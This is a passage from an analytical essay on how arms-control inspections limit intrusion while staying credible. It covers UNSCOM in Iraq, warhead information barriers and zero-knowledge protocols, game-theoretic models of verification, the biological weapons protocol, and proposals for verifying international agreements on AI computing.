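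It is well established that inspectors eavesdropped on Iraq with help from foreign intelligence services, which saw the recordings. The claim that equipment was hidden in the camera network rests on the *Post*'s unnamed sources and documents. The American government did not confirm it and maintained that it had helped UNSCOM only to disarm Iraq. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman from 1997, denied letting any government use the inspectors for its own spying. Ritter said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping in 1998 and kept much of what it collected for itself. In 2002 Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said that the United States and other powers had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam's movements. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed buildings used by the security units. Several commentators suspected that inspectors'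 information had helped to choose the targets, but nobody has proved it publicly.

Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and had expelled the Americans among them in 1997. The accusation gave Iraq an excuse for obstruction, but it was also partly true, and after January 1999 UNSCOM's defenders could no longer dismiss it.

The inspectors had left Iraq just before the December bombing, and UNSCOM never went back. The Security Council replaced it a year later with UNMOVIC, which Iraq did not admit until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start, and the bombing gave it another reason to refuse them, so the spying was only one cause of the gap in inspections. But the reports of spying made it much harder for Russia, China and France to defend UNSCOM, even if they had wanted to. For nearly four years, neither commission could enter Iraq to check what governments claimed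 about its weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly because of those claims, and their search teams then found no such weapons.

Sellström thinks relying on intelligence also damaged the inspectors' judgement. He says the wish to overthrow Saddam made Western agencies lose their objectivity, and they kept supplying stories of Iraqi cheating. He adds that many people outside the West still see inspectorates as instruments of Western control.

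UNMOVIC's rules addressed some of these faults. The United Nations employed and paid its inspectors. Hans Blix, who led it, said he would take intelligence from governments but give none in return. These rules made it harder for a government to openly place a spy on the staff. They would not have exposed a listening device inside a camera relay, because finding one means taking the equipment apart and knowing what every component does.

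### A device that shows only pass or fail

The risk of inspectors learning too much is greatest with nuclear warheads. American and Russian treaties have limited missiles and bombers, and used them to count warheads indirectly, partly because nobody could check a warhead directly without revealing its design. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) attributes the absence of a broader treaty to this secrecy. Such a treaty would have to cover warheads in storage, and inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container offered for dismantling holds a real warhead, because the state might otherwise hand over a dummy and keep the weapon.

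Measuring radiation from the container would answer the question, but it would also reveal more than inspectors need to know. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so inspectors with a good detector can work out the plutonium's composition, and neutron counts help show how much there is. The Los Alamos paper *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* points out that the instruments nuclear inspectors normally trust would give them classified information here.

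An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a permitted answer. In the usual design, the detector and the computer that reads it sit inside a sealed enclosure. The computer compares each measurement with an agreed threshold, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

Both sides now have to trust the box. The host must be sure that it leaks nothing, for example through a hidden transmitter or a memory that the inspector could read later. The inspector must be sure that it is not rigged to show green regardless of what is in the container. Whichever side builds the box, the other has reason to distrust it. Examining the box after use would reassure the inspector, but by then it may hold the secret.

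The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes the aim as letting the two countries place plutonium and uranium from weapons under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, while the material was still in classified forms. The partners designed a measuring system called AVNG to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed mass. The system used gamma rays to determine the mix, and neutrons that arrived in bunches, as they do when nuclei split, to determine the amount of one isotope. Its computer could then calculate the total mass of plutonium from these two results.

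According to Smith's *AVNG*, the Americans paid for the system and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended for political reasons. It showed that engineers from two rival weapons programmes could agree on such a device and make it work. No government has used the system to check a weapon under a treaty.

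Britain and Norway tried a different pairing, of one country with nuclear weapons and one without. For their main exercise they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The inspectors made a familiarisation visit in 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor a pretend dismantling at a mock-up plant in Norway. There they field-tested two jointly designed information barriers for the first time (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Each country had built one from the same agreed design, so that each understood the whole device and could compare the other's copy with its own. The partners completed a second joint system in 2010 and held another exercise in Britain that December (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). Because these exercises involved friendly countries and no real warhead, they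 are weaker evidence about what a rival's engineers could hide in a circuit board.

Random selection gives some protection against rigged equipment. The inspector supplies *n* identical copies, the host takes all but two of them apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two. If two of the copies are rigged, the chance that exactly those two survive is

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With ten copies, this chance is one in 45. But a single rigged copy out of ten would survive one time in five, which is far too often if one leaking device is enough to reveal the secret. The method also assumes that the host would recognise a rigged copy when taking it apart, but a modern chip has millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for an X-ray image to resolve.

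### Comparing two objects without measuring either

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting secret information at all. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles, *N*, without revealing the number. She secretly prepares two buckets with 100 − *N* marbles in each. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If he finds 100 in both, the cups matched, and he has learned nothing about *N*. If the cups differ, Alice can prepare the buckets so that one pairing gives 100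 in both, but half the time Bob will choose the other pairing and catch her. After five rounds she has about a 3 per cent chance of not being caught.

In the warhead version, the cups are a reference warhead, which the inspector already accepts as real, and the item under test. The buckets are rows of small tubes filled with gel, in which a passing neutron can turn a tiny droplet into a visible bubble. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure:

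1. The two sides agree on a number of bubbles, *N*max, which each tube would show if the neutron beam met no object at all.
2. The inspector chooses the angles and positions she wants to measure.
3. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would let through to each tube, and secretly preloads the tube with the rest, so that *N*preload + *N*expected = *N*max.
4. The inspector chooses which set of tubes goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item.
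5. Both sides expose the items to the beam and count the bubbles.

If the items match, every tube shows *N*max apart from random scatter, and the scatter is the same as with no object there. The inspector could have predicted this result, so she learns nothing about the design from it. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could rig. An honest host's secret is safe, but if the host presents a false item, the cancellation fails and the measurement may expose part of the secret.

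Glaser and colleagues first tried this in a computer simulation. They tested whether it could detect lead substituted for the tungsten rings in a 19-centimetre ball of nested materials, which weapons engineers use to calibrate imaging equipment. With 60 to 65 tubes, a test set to wrongly fail 5 per cent of genuine items missed fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a set of slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), includes a subtler simulated fraud, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, or 7 per cent of the total.

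*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a later physical experiment at Princeton. The researchers arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood to represent the warhead and put seven preloaded tubes behind them. They then compared a matching arrangement and four fakes with the reference, adding up ten exposures for each.

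| Item under the hood | Chance of a genuine item giving a result at least this uneven |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47 per cent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The last fake would have failed a test that rejects 5 per cent of genuine items, but passed one that rejects only 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement in such cases. They also calculate what happens if a host offers nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with tubes prepared to match. The host avoids detection if the inspector gives the one genuine set of tubes to the reference, a one in ten chance, or if the measurement misses the mismatch. If the measurement misses one mismatch in ten, the host has a 19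 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

In 2015, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, raised harder objections in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the method proves only that the items are alike, so ten identical empty containers would pass. Inspectors must therefore have another reason to believe that the reference item is genuine, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile, and must keep it under guard until every comparison is over. Although the protocol protects the weapon's design, these steps require more seals, escorts and time at sensitive bases, so much of the ordinary intrusion remains.

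Honest mistakes could also reveal information about a warhead. A warhead placed slightly off centre would leave faint edges in the bubble counts. If the beam failed to switch on, the tubes would show the preload itself, which is the warhead's image in negative. A small, constant misalignment might pass every test and still reveal something to an inspector who added up the results of many. Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the tubes without developing the film, then letting the host check the tubes in private for sensitive information before releasing them. The inspector can develop the film afterwards to confirm that the host changed nothing. The host could withhold tubes that revealed too much, but this would look just like an attempt to hide a fake warhead.

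### Newer barriers, simple and clever

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hides the measurement with a physical mask. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a system in which the host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam with the warhead. Inspectors can compare two items measured through the same filter, but they can infer at most the combined properties of the item and the filter.

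The group's *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier simple enough to take apart and understand. It replaces the computer with about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts large enough to test one by one, and only 15 of them ever carry the raw signal. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and lower-energy neutrons take longer to reach the detector. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one for energies at which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies at which it does not, and discards everything else. A row of lights shows the count.

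They tested it at a national laboratory in Washington State, with a foil of highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium as the fake. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a gap six times the measurement uncertainty. The genuine item gave nearly the same ratio on two different days.

The test objects were flat pieces of metal at opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues have yet to test plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source's output varied by more than 15 per cent within one day, so they based the result on two days when it was steady. Someone could also hide a means of cheating in the detector, cables or power supply, and there is no agreed procedure for certifying them. Even so, the host's engineers can examine 500 ordinary components in a way they cannot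 examine a chip.

Chinese researchers have moved in the opposite direction, towards software that is more capable and harder to examine. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes training a neural network to recognise warheads instead of relying on a reference warhead, which may be a fake or reveal its own design. A neutron source makes the uranium in the item split, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes. The host plugs 60 per cent of the holes in a pattern unknown to the inspector. This scrambles the image before it reaches 1,024 bubble detectors, and the network outputs 1 for a warhead or 0 for a fake.

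The work is a computer simulation. The fakes included a warhead with uranium enriched to 49 per cent instead of 96 and another missing four kilograms of uranium. Their simulated readings differed visibly from those of a genuine item. Lyu and colleagues report that the network can tell genuine from fake, but give no error rate. They argue that an inspector cannot work back from the scrambled image to the design, but do not describe any attempt to do so.

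The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. The paper counts this as a success because it shows that the verdict does not depend on the warhead's secret shape. That may be right for a treaty that limits uranium, but inspectors enforcing a limit on warheads need to tell a weapon from loose metal. Otherwise, a host with spare uranium could hand over the metal and keep the weapon. Training the network is also difficult because both sides would run the simulations together, using data the host declares. If the data are too vague, the network may learn the wrong thing, but exact data would reveal what the barrier was meant to protect.

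### The Glass Perimeter

Inspecting a data centre raises the same problem as inspecting a warhead. The owner will not show a rival its AI models or its customers' questions, and the rival will not take the owner's word for what the chips are doing. The Glass Perimeter, a 2026 draft proposal by Naci Cankaya, assumes that neither side will ever trust a chip the other has handled, so it lets each side use its own computers and connects them only by light.

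All data leaving the building travels along an optical fibre. A splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, sends a copy to the inspectors' computer. That computer sees all of the data but is allowed to pass on little more than a hash of each piece, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single character changes the hash completely. Nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash, though someone who guessed them exactly could confirm the guess.

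The owner independently calculates the same hash and compares the two before letting the message out. The inspectors trust the computer because their side built it, and the owner doesn't need to trust it because the owner can check every message it sends. The digital signature attached to each hash needs care, because several common methods let the signer hide a little data by varying the signature.

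The hashes are a fixed record of what left the building. Later the inspecting side picks an output, at random or on suspicion, and asks for an audit. The owner must supply the original question and the AI model to a sealed room inside the data centre. The inspecting side's computer there reruns the calculation and checks that the output matches the recorded hash. It can also examine the contents in any other way, perhaps using an AI as the information barrier, but it sends out only a signed verdict.

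The number of audits needed depends on how much cheating the treaty can tolerate. If a share *f* of all outputs breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits find no violations is (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean audits, the inspecting side can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the outputs were forbidden, and after 10,000, that less than 0.03 per cent were.

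As in a nuclear store, random checks are unlikely to catch a violation that needs only one item. In a data centre that sends out a million answers a day, 10,000 random audits would have a one in 100 chance of picking a single answer that explained how to make a lethal virus. Inspectors monitoring the fibre would also miss anything that stays inside the building or leaves on a drive in somebody's pocket, so they would still have to search for other cables and watch the doors.

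Cankaya designed the scheme for AI models that are already answering questions. Training is harder to audit because thousands of chips work together for long periods, and a check might mean repeating the work on all of them. The repeat must also match the original bit for bit, which large AI systems do not normally guarantee. Cankaya stresses that the scheme is still a proposal and that many parts need extensive work.

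## Which features kept intrusion limited while keeping the check credible?

UNSCOM neither limited intrusion nor provided a credible check. Iraq had good reason to fear what the inspectors were learning, and American leaders still did not believe that Iraq had disarmed. Compared with UNSCOM, the inspectors at Votkinsk reassured their own government much more while learning much less about their hosts.

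Rival states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they rarely do, and arrangements like the one at Votkinsk are unusual. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors with enough access to remove the fear of secret cheating would also learn how to defeat the inspected state in a war.

### The range between too little and too much

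Their model has two states, A and B, with a dispute between them. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit monitors, and whether to invest secretly in new weapons. If A detects the investment, it can withdraw its offer, build weapons of its own or attack. Let *τ* be the probability that A detects a secret investment in any one period. B can raise *τ* by opening its sites. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

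*τ*min ≤ *τ* ≤ *τ*max

If the level of inspection is below *τ*min, B does better by cheating. Once it rises above *τ*max, A learns so much about B's forces that it does better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If *τ*min is higher than *τ*max, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

The lower limit comes from B's temptation to cheat:

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

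On the right, B spends *k* trying to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is worth *G* more to B than punishment would be. *δ*, slightly below 1, discounts gains that arrive one period later. On the left, *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can offer B up to all of it as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. B also loses it if the attempt fails and A detects it.

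Suppose *S* is 1, *G* is 4, *k* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.95. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If B's chance rises to 20 per cent, A needs at least a 62 per cent chance. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

The upper limit comes from what A could do with its knowledge:

*1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)*

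*W(τ)* is what A can expect from attacking or racing after it has monitored B at level *τ*. *N* is what B can expect once it has new weapons, and *C* is what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and then fails to arm. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, and the right side is the value of all periods together. The agreement has to be worth more than the sum of A's option of exploiting what it knows and B's option of expelling the inspectors. As inspections reveal more, *W(τ)* rises until the agreement is no longer worth enough to keep both sides in it.

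If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, *W* would stay the same at every level of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two sides could then always reach an agreement without perfect detection, however tempting it was to cheat. Managed access and information barriers are valuable because they bring inspections closer to revealing only whether B is complying.

The minimum intrusion needed for a credible check also depends on the rule. A state that secretly builds one bomb gains far more under a total ban than under a limit of 100, so a ban needs closer monitoring.

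Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, though they acknowledge that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies might be punished anyway. They also assume that each side knows how much the other stands to lose, which was not true in Iraq.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. In Iraq, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing one. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger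 the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this conflict Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war in 2003. They themselves report that Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep permanent inspectors out.

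Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen the "bareness of the cupboard", as a British minister put it, it would have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

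The Cold War cases include a failed 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers, the 1972 SALT I agreement, and the INF Treaty. In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections almost anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round it asked for the narrower monitoring later used at Votkinsk, which put far fewer secrets at risk. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

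These cases fit the model well, but most of the evidence is what officials said about inspections, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite security as the objection. The Soviet change of mind also fits the model poorly. The secrets at the missile plants were the same in 1987 as in 1983, but different leaders thought them less important. The upper limit on monitoring therefore depends partly on who is judging it.

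### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe trace the two limits to two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, which depends on an object's size and shape, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, inspectors must see more, which raises the lower limit. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors who examine it will also learn about many other things, which lowers the upper limit.

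Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few other uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Forbidden use hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

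They call the bottom right box a "dead zone". Space weapons moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Proving that the shuttle was harmless would have required inspections. By then the same kinds of spacecraft also guided ordinary military forces and carried commercial traffic, and in 1984 the American government told Congress that the disclosures from inspections would be an unacceptable risk.

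Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same machines can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But they are separate from most other industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but did not fear that the inspectors would learn about the rest of the country's defences.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I succeeding where the 1964 freeze had failed. Vaynman and Volpe instead point out that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads, while by 1971 the missiles sat in silos that American analysts could easily distinguish from a space centre. Both changes happened in the same few years, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

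Vaynman and Volpe assigned the technologies to categories themselves, and one placement looks doubtful. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons whose civilian counterparts are found throughout the economy. Yet they put chemical technology among those with few other uses, where a treaty with inspections is possible, and modern biotechnology in the "dead zone". The categories fit the history better this way than they would if both technologies were in the same category.

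The parties can also make cheating easier to recognise by banning some uses they would otherwise allow. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspections, but the ban would have severely disrupted ordinary life.

### Eight features and their limits

The nuclear, chemical and satellite regimes used different combinations of the features below.

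| Feature | How it limits intrusion | How it supports credibility | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce, detectable object | Inspectors can ignore places that do not contain it | A cheat needs time to get it and leaves traces | A tiny amount is enough, or the object has many lawful uses |
| A threshold of significance | Inspectors can leave small quantities alone | Inspectors concentrate on violations that matter | One item can do great harm, or progress makes smaller amounts dangerous |
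| Self-declaration | The party reports on itself, so inspectors search less | Other evidence can expose a false report, which is itself a breach | Inspectors have no means of looking for what the party left out |
| Random sampling | Inspectors open some containers and leave the rest | The party cannot know which ones to keep honest | The violation fits in one container, or the list is incomplete |
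| Scarce inspections | A quota or a high bar for requests restricts how much inspectors see | Any site could be next | Nobody dares to request one |
| A duty to resolve suspicion | The party chooses what to show | An unexplained refusal becomes evidence | Inspectors accept a poor substitute, or governments ignore the refusal |
| Filtered output | Inspectors get an answer without the data behind it | They can check objects that would otherwise stay closed | Someone rigs the device, or the agreed question misses the violation |
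| An independent inspectorate | Rival governments do not receive the raw findings | Other states can believe a finding that no rival produced | A government's spies get inside it |

The first two features matter most because they determine how little inspectors need to see. The others often depend on them. Random sampling, as in a nuclear store, saves effort only when a serious violation needs many items. A filter needs a physical property that separates a violation from lawful activity and that a device can measure. An independent inspectorate has to ask to see everything if it has nothing definite to look for.

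A regime can do without most of these features if the first is strong enough. SALT I could do without inspectors, sampling and filters because missile silos are hard to hide. It is much harder to make up for a weak first feature with the others, as the case of biological weapons shows.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose official purpose was to make vaccines and medicines and which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned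 how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. American and British experts visited some of the civilian institutes in the following years, but never got into the main military laboratories.

Most of the eight features would have helped inspectors little. Bacteria multiply, so a weapons programme can start from one vial, and inspectors cannot account for bacteria by quantity as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. The convention sets no forbidden quantity and allows dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so finding anthrax on a filter in a vaccine laboratory would not show what anyone meant to do with it.

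A duty to resolve suspicion is more promising against a programme as large as the Soviet one. A government that has built plants able to make anthrax by the ton, and chambers for testing how it spreads through the air, has much more to explain than a team working in a few rooms.

Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger of the Arms Control Association. The draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations on request. Even its supporters noticed it getting weaker. *Article IX*, by Kenyon, Pearson and Sims, compares it with the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties, which both require their organisations to carry out international verification. The biological weapons draft included similar wording in 1997, but it was gone by October 1998.

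In Geneva in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part in the talks backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement, as Pearson, Dando and Sims recount in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

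In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley was saying that the inspections were both below the lower limit and above the upper one, which is possible if *τ*min is higher than *τ*max. More access would have addressed the first complaint but made the second worse.

*The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the published text of Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks earlier, also reports the view of another witness, the former ambassador James Leonard, who accepted that the draft protocol was flawed but thought that completing it would still make the United States safer. The protocol might have made a government less sure of keeping a programme secret, which would strengthen Leonard's case, but a clean report might also have made everyone else complacent. The Soviet programme supports both possibilities, since Biopreparat would have had to get through regular visits, but its institutes did make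 some vaccines to show visitors.

American opposition may not have been the only obstacle. Some governments refused to accept any text until they won concessions, and the parties also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against germs.

A quarter-century later, the convention still has no formal verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes talks in August about setting up another group to discuss verification. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on about 93.5 per cent of their draft report but were still arguing about whether any future arrangement could be legally binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that they had five negotiating days left. The final session was due to open on 7 December 2026.

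### Large-scale computing

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one until someone examines its code, and governments will not show that code because the same technology is used throughout their armed forces and industries.

That prediction concerns rules about what AI systems are for. Rules about the computing behind them have a better chance, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on such rules and considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would let inspectors leave smaller users alone. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what its owners claimed, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody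 had a hidden data centre.

From published research and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues identify six layers of evidence:

1. Security features inside the chips could record what they run.
2. Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, for confidential analysis.
3. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, and inspectors could compare these with the declared work.
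4. Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Governments could use their own intelligence services.

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The value of having six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time. If a cheat could defeat the first three together, for instance by tampering with the hardware before it reached the building, the violation would escape the remaining three about 12 per cent of the time.

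The first three layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until engineers make substantial progress, and the power-meter study found much the same for a single chip. The last three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work if the workforce were loyal. Human evidence succeeded when Pasechnik defected, though that was more than a decade after the Soviet programme began. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verification system could leak secrets and concentrate power, and suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

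The computing threshold is also likely to become outdated, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2050 as it is now. The computer scientist Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less computing, so a run under the limit may eventually produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question.

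AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to avoid the technical problems by giving up most secrecy. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, with AI programs helping them search, but could not change anything. They could also question staff and walk around the data centres. Many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring equipment is in place.

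Inspectors with that much access could check rules that they could not check with a power meter, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human supervision. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips they had counted, then check satellite pictures and electricity use.

The proposal responds to the upper limit by arguing that the secrets are already lost. Staff move between companies, and spies can bribe employees or break into networks, so inspectors would learn little that a determined state could not steal. If that is right, *W(τ)* is already high and inspections would hardly raise it. But spies get only some of the secrets, late and with errors, while inspectors would read everything as it happens. The proposal also says that if either country refused inspection or later withdrew its permission, the other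 could sabotage its training runs or attack its chips with malicious software. An inspector who had spent a year reading the logs would know which systems to attack. The upper limit describes this danger, and a government that expected it would hesitate to let the inspectors in.

Whole-Lab Inspection compares its inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors had much less access, and at Votkinsk the Americans never entered the plant. The proposal is closer to what the United States wanted from Iraq, which Iraq refused. Two equally frightened powers might still agree to it, since each would be reading the other's messages. The proposal depends on that fear, and its supporters acknowledge that it needs a political shock first.

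### What the treaty record can and cannot measure

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 people to spend two days searching its data for lessons that apply to AI.

The clearest pattern is that international bodies do more of the inspecting when an agreement has more than two parties. In two-party agreements, the parties themselves carry out 58 of the 61 mechanisms, according to Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues in *Who Watches?*. In larger agreements, the parties carry out 53 per cent and international bodies the rest. International bodies handle only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that deal with challenges. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*,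 explain that two states can inspect each other but hundreds cannot easily arrange to do so, and that a suspect finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

They also found that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national sensors appear in two-party agreements. For AI, they recommend a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors. Unusual computer use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. This would avoid the reluctance that has kept challenge inspections for chemical weapons unused, but every false alarm would also trigger an inspection.

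In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored each agreement's "verification intensity" from 0 to 100 by combining six properties. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet strategic weapons, 1991) | 58.69 |
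| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on the most dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but there were large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous, scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does, and that the highest scores went to agreements between two equal powers that could each demand the same from the other.

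The score is of limited use for choosing features because it counts deep access as a strength. A treaty that gave the same assurance with less access would be better but would score lower. The score also measures the terms of agreements rather than how well they worked. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members enter any station on the continent at any time, which is more than START I allowed, but it gets less than a third of START I's score. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, though they provide a tool for changing them.

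The data have other weaknesses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in the same database where the other two teams count 31. With so few treaties, one or two can shift an average. The database also leaves out negotiations that failed, such as the one on the biological protocol, so it cannot show which features would have saved them.

### Three inspections or seven?

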